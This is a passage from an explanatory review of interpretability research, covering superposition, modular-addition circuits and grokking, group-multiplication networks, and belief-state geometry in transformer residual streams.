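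The network was still hard to read after the researchers found the interference. To describe the whole network, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. They chose a transcoder because they assumed the neurons were polysemantic, a premise that the autumn's papers later disputed. The full description has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But in a random sample of all the weights, nearly half were helpful on average. If that holds throughout, the cleaned-up description still has many more weights than the network had parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the units they used to describe the network, and that better units would give a sparser description.

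### What counts as one concept

Only some of the 2026 results can test the two views without someone having to judge whether two things are related. One test is whether later neurons read the car back out of the dog neurons, and another is whether a decomposition yields more components than there are neurons. Both results favour the critics of superposition among neurons, but the first comes from a single old circuit and the second depends on one method. Interference weights also require no such judgment, and they favour superposition in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it too. Together, the results fit a superposition hypothesis with a narrower scope than it used to have.

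The figures that attracted most attention, such as the 90% of neuron poles with one main job, depend on what counts as a job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, lists several criteria in current use for calling a neuron monosemantic, or having a single meaning. One is that the neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs. Another is that it plays a single causal role, and a third is that it can't be split into smaller components. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron meets the second because its effect is the same each time, but it fails the first because its inputs have nothing in common except the answer.

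Cammarata describes a similar case, in which a neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have several unrelated uses, until it became clear that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The software had looked only at the preceding text, so it missed the connection. Discoveries like this can show that a neuron was wrongly judged polysemantic. They can also make it too easy to judge a neuron monosemantic, because a patient investigator can find some link between almost any two things. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars would count as monosemantic if "things with two round shapes side by side" were accepted as one concept.

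Whether a layer is in superposition depends on what counts as a feature, because superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each with a clear meaning, and the model recalls each fact by activating three of them together. There are about 166 million such combinations. If each fact counts as a feature, the layer could represent far more features than it has neurons, and would then be in superposition. If only the 1,000 meanings count, the layer has one neuron per feature and is not in superposition, even though its weights and behaviour are the same.

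The percentages would mean more if researchers fixed the criterion first and compared real neurons with something that should fail it. A rater could judge each neuron's inputs alongside sets of inputs drawn from several neurons, without knowing which was which. If the rater also judged most of the mixed sets to have "one main job", the 90% estimate would be little evidence about neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that estimate.

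## How does a hunch about a network become an explanation?

Small networks trained to add two numbers modulo a prime are among the most completely explained. Modulo 113, the count goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check any claim about the network on all of them. Researchers found the algorithm by looking inside the network and testing what they saw, and no one could derive parts of it until later.

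### A pattern and an algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data.

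Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that activations inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This was unexpected, because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to mark 5 as the neighbour of 4. To measure the pattern, the researchers applied a Fourier transform to the lists that the network looks up for its 113 input numbers. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had much strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

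A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Nanda worked out from the weights how the network could add numbers by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network places a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb, by storing the cosine and sine of each. It then multiplies these values together to get the coordinates of the combined angle:

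cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Attention can do some of this multiplication, because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both can be waves in the inputs. The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113. For the inputs 100 and 50, the answer 37 gives 100 + 50 − 37 = 113, which is a whole number of turns round the circle. The network therefore needs no separate step for wrapping around.

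A single frequency would give the right answer, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves separates it clearly from the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies, but −0.56 at frequency 52. The network adds all five waves, which reinforce one another only at the correct sum.

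### Testing it

If this account is right, the network's scores should be close to a weighted sum of five cosines. Nanda and colleagues fitted such a sum, and it explained 95% of the variation in the scores. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency.

The researchers then ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. This improvement suggests that whatever the account leaves out is mostly noise. They also tested the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

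Knowing the circuit also let the researchers track its development during training. They defined *restricted loss* as the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. As the circuit then began to form, excluded loss rose and restricted loss fell, although the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. From about pass 9,400, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The circuit behind this apparently sudden jump, known as grokking, had been growing for thousands of passes.

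Four more runs from other random starting points went through the same phases. The trained networks used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, though the frequencies differed from run to run. All five runs finished memorising by about pass 1,400, but the later phases came at different times, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when.

Barez and colleagues point out another limit of measures like these. Researchers typically derive them from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so they have to understand the trained network first. Barez and colleagues also describe a later account of grokking that did produce predictions. In this account, a memorising circuit competes with a general one that is more efficient under weight decay. Its proponents predicted, and then observed, that a network can go back to memorising if training continues on too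 little data, and that some networks will generalise only partly.

### The same circle, a different algorithm

The ablations showed that the network depended on its circles, but not how it combined the points on them, since any network that uses circles will fail without them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that combine the points differently. They called the algorithm above the Clock and noted that it depends on multiplication, which attention can supply. They therefore trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so that attention could not multiply, and compared it with a standard one. Both added numbers modulo 59 and arranged them in circles.

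The transformer with constant attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, in which the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between them is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, and the network has to work out which line that is. The angle in this formula is only half of w(a+b), and the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Absolute values take care of both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value easily, by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The score for answer c is then approximately

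|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the same for every c and never negative, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, but it does change the margin over the other answers. The table gives the scores for four pairs that all add up to 5 modulo 7, using a single circle with k = 1.

| Inputs | Clock: score for 5 | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: score for 5 | Pizza: best wrong answer |
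|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms answer 5 for all four pairs. The Clock gives 5 the same lead each time, but the Pizza's lead shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08 as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the exact centre, although the two sums are different. No two points are exactly opposite when the modulus is an odd prime, but some come close.

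Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. For each network, they took the score given to the right answer and divided its spread among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread among all pairs. A low ratio means a − b largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula implies. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs. A network that only averages the points should respond the same way to a small change in either one. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with standard attention.

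In a further test, they deleted all but one circle from the network with constant attention. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, so the network had been using several circles to compensate for the values at which each one was weak. For each of three isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. Without a second formula for comparison, they could easily have taken the 75% fit as rough confirmation of the Clock.

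The Clock formula also failed to predict one result. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the standard network, its scores varied with a + b. They could only conjecture that the final step was imperfect.

"The Clock and the Pizza" tests when each algorithm appears by training many networks with attention set at different points between constant and standard. As attention became stronger, the learned algorithm switched clearly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. A researcher can therefore make a reasonable guess about which algorithm a new network of this type will learn. However, the boundary comes from fitting a curve to finished training runs, and the explanation that greater width makes MLPs more useful relative to attention was proposed only after the results were known.

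These results apply to networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which most of the networks did not do. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, about 34% of those with one layer had circular arrangements, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

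Researchers still use the ratio as a test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks that add modulo 31, far above the 0.6 cutoff below which Zhong and colleagues classify a network as a Pizza. A high value means only that a − b has little influence on the scores, so it is stronger evidence against the Pizza than for the Clock.

Clock and Pizza can be counted as two algorithms or one, depending on how much detail matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of one. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies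 together leave only one. On this view, Clock and Pizza produce these sets differently but combine them in the same way.

### Two readings of one network

Addition modulo a prime is one example of a group, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing two shuffles in a row is equivalent to a single shuffle, and the result can depend on which comes first.

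Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of groups like this one. Their hypothesis came from representation theory, a branch of mathematics. They trace the project to a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations.

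For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The sum of the diagonal entries of a rotation by w(a+b−c) is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score. This suggested a general algorithm in which the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for c and uses the sum of the diagonal entries as the score. That sum is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when c is the right answer.

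Chughtai and colleagues had evidence that looked strong, but they had not shown in detail how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. In a network trained on S₅, just two patterns derived from representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only those patterns reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the main product matrix from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The researchers inferred the multiplication from the presence of the product, which accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in most of the neurons.

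In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They began by looking at the weights and activations, and made a histogram of the input one neuron received from each shuffle. The values fell into a few tight clusters. Each cluster matched a coset, which is a set of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that move the first card to fifth place.

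They proposed that neurons check for such properties without multiplying any matrices. For example, a neuron might check whether two shuffles together move the first card to fifth place. The earlier shuffle contributes a number that depends only on where it puts the first card, say 2 for second place. The later shuffle contributes a negative number that depends only on which place it moves to fifth, so −2 for second place. The two contributions cancel exactly when the combined shuffle has the property. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. For five cards, there are 25 such checks, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

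Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters, while flipping just one reduced it to 0%. The loss fell when they replaced ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, with the absolute value, which does not. They argued that the matrix account does not predict this improvement, and that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a one-dimensional case where the matrices are just the numbers 1 and −1.

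Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. The network had learned small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For S₅, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such a set has both the representation pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the clusters that Stander and colleagues saw. These neurons come in families, with at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, and the sum over a family favours the right answer.

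Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. The program had to run faster than trying every input. If the explanation misses something important, the proof should fail. On 100 new networks trained on S₅, the program proved a minimum of 0% every time when it used the coset explanation. With the new explanation, it proved at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. It proved nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these had a different structure from the one the explanation describes. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof could also fail because its strategy was looser than necessary.

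They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results again seemed to support it. The original results were therefore weaker evidence for the explanation than they had seemed.

The new account also explains which representations networks tend to learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected these to be the ones with smaller matrices. But across 50 training runs, networks often learned larger ones, and of two representations with matrices of the same size, they learned one much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the more common one needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, whereas the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer. The smaller the set a representation of S₅ needs, the more often networks learn it. Wu and colleagues found this rule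 after the frequencies were known, but anyone could test it by calculating the set sizes for another group before training the networks.

### Deriving the waves

None of this explained why training should produce waves or representations. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) offered a reason about ten months after Nanda and colleagues' paper. It assumes that training ends with the largest possible margin for weights of a given overall size. The margin is the gap between the score for the right answer and the highest score for a wrong one. In a simplified network whose neurons square their input, the solution with the largest margin uses Fourier features. Wu and colleagues note that for other groups, the largest-margin solution has to match what Chughtai and colleagues observed. The theorem for modular addition requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113. It doesn't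 describe how training reaches the largest-margin solution.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, derived the path as well. They studied two-layer networks whose weights start very small, so at first every neuron has almost no effect on the output. Each neuron slowly turns towards the direction that best matches the remaining error, and when one has grown large enough to affect the output noticeably, the loss drops sharply. The remaining neurons then turn towards whatever error is left.

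For modular addition with squaring neurons, Kunin and colleagues proved that the best direction is a wave with a single frequency. That frequency depends on the encoding, the list of numbers that represents each input. The network learns the strongest frequency in the encoding first, which leaves a problem of the same form without that frequency. In one experiment, they added numbers modulo 20 using an encoding made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero as the network learns each wave. The trained network learned the waves in that order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched its loss curve. Fourier features were familiar by 2025, but deriving the order in which they appear was new.

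The derivation cannot explain why Nanda and colleagues' network learned to use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. That network used the standard encoding, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, in which all frequencies are equally strong and so tie in the ranking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how random starting weights can break the tie. Each neuron begins with a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete until one dominates. Which one dominates depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its waves line up.

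With many neurons, this process should use every frequency about equally. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this in two-layer networks trained on all input pairs. But the transformer that started this line of research used only five frequencies out of 56. Unlike those networks, it had attention and strong weight decay, and it was trained on less than a third of the input pairs. The derivations do not explain how these differences produce so few frequencies.

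*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the derivation to every finite group, including the shuffles, and to sequences of any length. It proves that two-layer networks of this kind learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on the encoding. This supports Chughtai and colleagues' choice of representations as the basic units. It does not settle how the networks in the dispute combine representations, because those networks use ReLU and the proof covers only neurons that compute a polynomial, such as a square.

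The assumption about the number of neurons also matters. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron does not always settle on a single frequency, so the waves are not a consequence of the task alone. Because Kunin, Marchetti and their colleagues train on every possible input, their derivations don't explain how a network trained on 30% of the pairs learns to answer the rest correctly, which is what Nanda and colleagues set out to explain.

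## Has any theory predicted a network's internal structure before anyone looked?

Most findings in the field came before anyone could derive them from theory. Nanda and colleagues, for example, saw waves in a network that adds numbers well before a derivation existed. The clearest exception is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated an intricate shape from the process that generated a transformer's training data, then found that shape in the transformer's residual stream. They used computational mechanics, a body of mathematics that grew out of research on chaotic systems and describes what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible.

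### Calculating the shape

The training data came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between states an observer can't see and emits a visible symbol at each step. The main experiment used three states and three letters, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

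Someone who knows these rules can work out how probable each state is, given the letters so far. In computational mechanics, this list of probabilities is a belief state. After each letter x, the observer replaces the current belief η with a new one:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is a row of three probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits the letter x. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

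For the letter A, the matrix has the rows (0.765, 0.00375, 0.00375), (0.0425, 0.0675, 0.00375) and (0.0425, 0.00375, 0.0675). The first entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in the first state and emitting its letter. Before any letter appears, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by the matrix gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers sum to 1/3, the probability of seeing an A, and dividing by that sum gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). B followed by A would give (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), because the latest letter counts most.

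We can draw three probabilities that sum to one as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter moves every point of the triangle into a smaller triangle that stretches towards that letter's corner. The beliefs an observer can reach after long sequences therefore form a fractal, made of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on. The matrices determine every detail of this fractal, so Shai and colleagues could draw it without looking at a network.

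Shai and colleagues had a reason to expect a network to represent these beliefs. Two sequences that lead to different beliefs may call for the same prediction now but different predictions later, so a network that discards the difference will eventually do worse. An older theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep all this information if it is a recurrent network, but Shai and colleagues had only a hypothesis for transformers.

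### Finding it in the residual stream

They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in ten-letter sequences. Its residual stream holds 64 numbers at each position. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that best matched the three calculated probabilities. When they plotted the results for all possible sequences, the fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

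A regression with 64 inputs might produce a pattern that isn't there. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same. They also kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong sequences, and the regression then placed all the points near the centre of the triangle. During training, the shape emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

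A network that represented only its next-letter probabilities would show the same fractal, because in this process a linear formula converts beliefs into those probabilities and back. To test this simpler explanation, Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. An observer of this process can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the calculated beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. The match with distances between next-bit probabilities was much weaker, with an R² of 0.31.

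Finding this shape required combining the activations of all layers, since no single layer contained it. The theory specifies what information the network needs, but not which layers will hold it. It also doesn't require the map to be linear. Another researcher had hand-built a transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linearity was a separate empirical discovery. Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network uses these representations to update its predictions.

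### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works through a sequence one letter at a time, but an attention head reads all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this difference. The transformer starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any letters and adds a separate correction for each letter, as if each were independent evidence.

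Older letters need smaller corrections because the hidden state may have changed since. Suppose the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. A letter makes its own state more likely than the others, and this difference is multiplied by (1 − 2x) − x = 1 − 3x at every step. If x is 0.15, a letter has 0.55 of its original weight after one step, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three.

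The attention weights in the trained transformer followed this decay and hardly depended on which letters appeared. However, Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed the decay before they connected it with the formula. They also had not expected attention to produce a different fractal before the MLP. The theory explained both findings only after they had seen them.

The theory also predicted, from a property of the data, how many attention heads a network would need. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter should count for its state, then against it, then for it again. A single head can't do this, because attention weights are never negative. In these cases, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, one handled the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the transformer learned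 the full geometry.

The calculated shapes fit best when a state emits its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and the fit gradually worsens outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues could not derive how the MLP turns the intermediate fractal into the final one.

### Several hidden factors

A text has many hidden properties at once, such as its topic, its tone and the position in a sentence, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this by merging the outputs of five independent processes into a single token, one of 432 possible tokens. A token's number doesn't show that it has five parts.

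A belief about one process is three probabilities that sum to one, so it has two dimensions. A joint belief about all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, so it has 242 dimensions. But because the processes are independent, a network can track them separately without losing information, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

The theory thus gave two possible numbers of dimensions, and the experiment supported the smaller. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, while a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the stream. Results were similar when the stream had 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint representation.

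Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about different processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately gives worse predictions. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if there was enough noise. A theory of optimal prediction does not imply this tendency to track the beliefs separately, which the researchers proposed as a hypothesis about transformers and then tested.

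The result also qualifies the usual account of superposition, in which directions overlap because a network has too few dimensions. Within the two dimensions for one process, points lie close together because they represent beliefs with similar consequences, and extra dimensions would not change that.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) moved on to pairs of processes in which each takes the other's output as its input. They proved that the beliefs stay separable if they start out uncorrelated. A linear map recovered both beliefs from a transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

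They also ran the causal test that was missing in 2024. They replaced the activations in the stream that encode the belief about one process with those from a different sequence, and left the belief about the other process alone. The theory uses the data-generating process to predict the next-token probabilities that this mixture of beliefs should produce. The prediction was successful, as the intervention closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and exactly those probabilities. The intervention did not work for every process they tried. They also showed that an observer who sees the symbols in less detail may no longer be able to track the processes separately.

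The theory extends beyond ordinary hidden Markov models. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) covers processes whose most compact description uses the mathematics of quantum states, and reports the expected shapes in recurrent networks as well as transformers.

### When nobody knows the process

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the process that generated the training data, but nobody can write down the hidden states of English or the probabilities of moving between them. As Simon and colleagues put it, data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though anyone can inspect every training example.

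In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues replied that any collection of token sequences can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model, if the model can have infinitely many states. This makes the framework very general, but it doesn't help predict a shape in a language model, because almost any shape is possible until someone specifies the process. They accepted that exact beliefs would be impossible to compute for natural language and would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress them. Their 2026 work on separate factors offers a partial answer. They argue that the largest models must be under extreme pressure to split the world into parts, but the networks they tested were small.

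*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the artificial processes but tested real language models. The researchers gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. The language models had learned from ordinary text, and the team had designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so the models were unlikely to have seen them before. Linear maps recovered the calculated beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, but recovered almost nothing when the researchers shuffled the beliefs. When beliefs contained more information than the next-letter probabilities, the maps recovered that extra information too.

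The team had picked processes that the models predict well, so the results don't show how often this happens. The models also didn't seem to use all the information in their activations. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead made the text more realistic. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary prose, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, arranged in a ring. The choice of direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on the ring. Because Jerpelea set the rules for these moves and could compute Gemma's probabilities under each push, Jerpelea could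 still calculate the ideal beliefs.

A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, represented those beliefs with an R² of 0.49, far below the values for artificial sequences. Much of that fit doesn't depend on the ring. A control transformer, trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven states, reached 0.41 on the same documents.

Jerpelea's other result is more specific. If the dynamics of a hidden variable shape its representation, the average activations for the eight states should form a circle in the order of the ring. At first they seemed to, but the averages included tokens just after a switch, when the activations may still reflect the previous state. That alone would make the averages for neighbouring states more similar. Jerpelea therefore used only the text before the first switch in each document. The obvious circle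 disappeared, but a weaker one remained, explaining 38% of the variation among the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true one fitted best. In the control transformers, it ranked near the middle. Jerpelea acknowledges that this variable, too, was imposed on the language from outside.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B's activations on web text without planting any structure. He looked for groups of SAE directions whose combined activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, and selected 13. If a group encodes a belief, the position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single direction does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three groups made from random directions did.

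This is weak evidence because there were only three random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five groups that passed would be real about 29% of the time. Steering the model along the shapes did not clearly separate real groups from random ones either, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The prediction was also much less specific than the one from 2024. Levinson could predict that such shapes would exist somewhere in the model, but not which variables they would represent or how their points would be distributed.

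### Deriving shapes from word counts

Researchers can also start from the data without knowing the hidden process. They already knew that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why, using only counts of how often words appear near each other.

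They worked with word embeddings, simple models that learn one fixed list of numbers for each word. Earlier research had shown how to calculate these lists from a table of word pairs. The entry for words i and j is approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would suggest. With enough dimensions, multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives back their entry in the table, under some simplifying assumptions.

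Karkada and colleagues assumed that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A made-up example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. We can place spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). The products are then about 0.45 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.45 for opposites. Adding a third number, 0.69, to every list raises all the products by about 0.475. A fourth number, which alternates between 0.27 and −0.27 from season to season, lowers the products for neighbours by about 0.075 and raises the others by the same amount, which gives the original entries. The third number is the same for every season and the fourth is small, so the seasons lie close to a circle, in calendar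 order.

The same reasoning applies to any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The coordinates are always waves, as in networks that learn modular addition, and the slowest waves are usually the strongest. For months and years, the entries fall roughly exponentially with distance in time, so Karkada and colleagues could calculate the whole curve after estimating a few numbers from Wikipedia. They compared it with embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

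| Finding | Known beforehand? | What the theory gave | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months form a circle | Yes | Waves that repeat a whole number of times a year | Close match in the embeddings and Gemma |
| Years form a rippled curve | Yes | Waves that do not complete whole cycles | Close match in both |
| Any two main dimensions for years trace a Lissajous curve, a looping figure made from two waves | No | The frequencies and relative sizes of the waves | Found in the embeddings, with kinks at the two world wars |
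| A linear probe can read the year from r dimensions | Yes, but not how the error falls | A squared error that falls in proportion to 1/r | The expected rate in the embeddings, on the years used to fit the probe |
| The circle of months survives without any counts of two months together | No | An explanation after the experiment | The circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions |

The kinks appear where the assumption fails. Wikipedia has a lot of text about the wars, so those years are not interchangeable with others. The circle remains when the month counts are removed because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also associated with particular times of year, and these associations preserve the months' positions.

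Even for word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues' theory generally did not predict the overall size of the curves correctly, although it predicted the frequencies and relative sizes well. For Gemma, they have no proof, only the observation that the shapes agree. They also made some exceptions after they had the data. When they identified the main dimensions for months in the embeddings, they left out "May" because it is also a verb. When they studied the map of US states in Gemma, they set aside the strongest pattern because it mostly separated names with two tokens from the rest. Both decisions are sensible, but a stricter test would have fixed them in advance.

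*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the derivation to many other kinds of symmetry. The theory again gives a circle for the months. It also reproduces a sphere of celestial objects, but other researchers had recently found that sphere in language models, so the theory explains a known result. Anyone who derives a known shape can choose the words, the statistics and the symmetry to match it, and will probably not publish the choices that failed. The risk of fitting the theory to the answer is smaller when the theory has few adjustable numbers and those numbers come from the text instead of the network, as they do for the months. It would be smaller still if someone calculated the shape for a family of words that nobody had examined, and published it before looking at the network.

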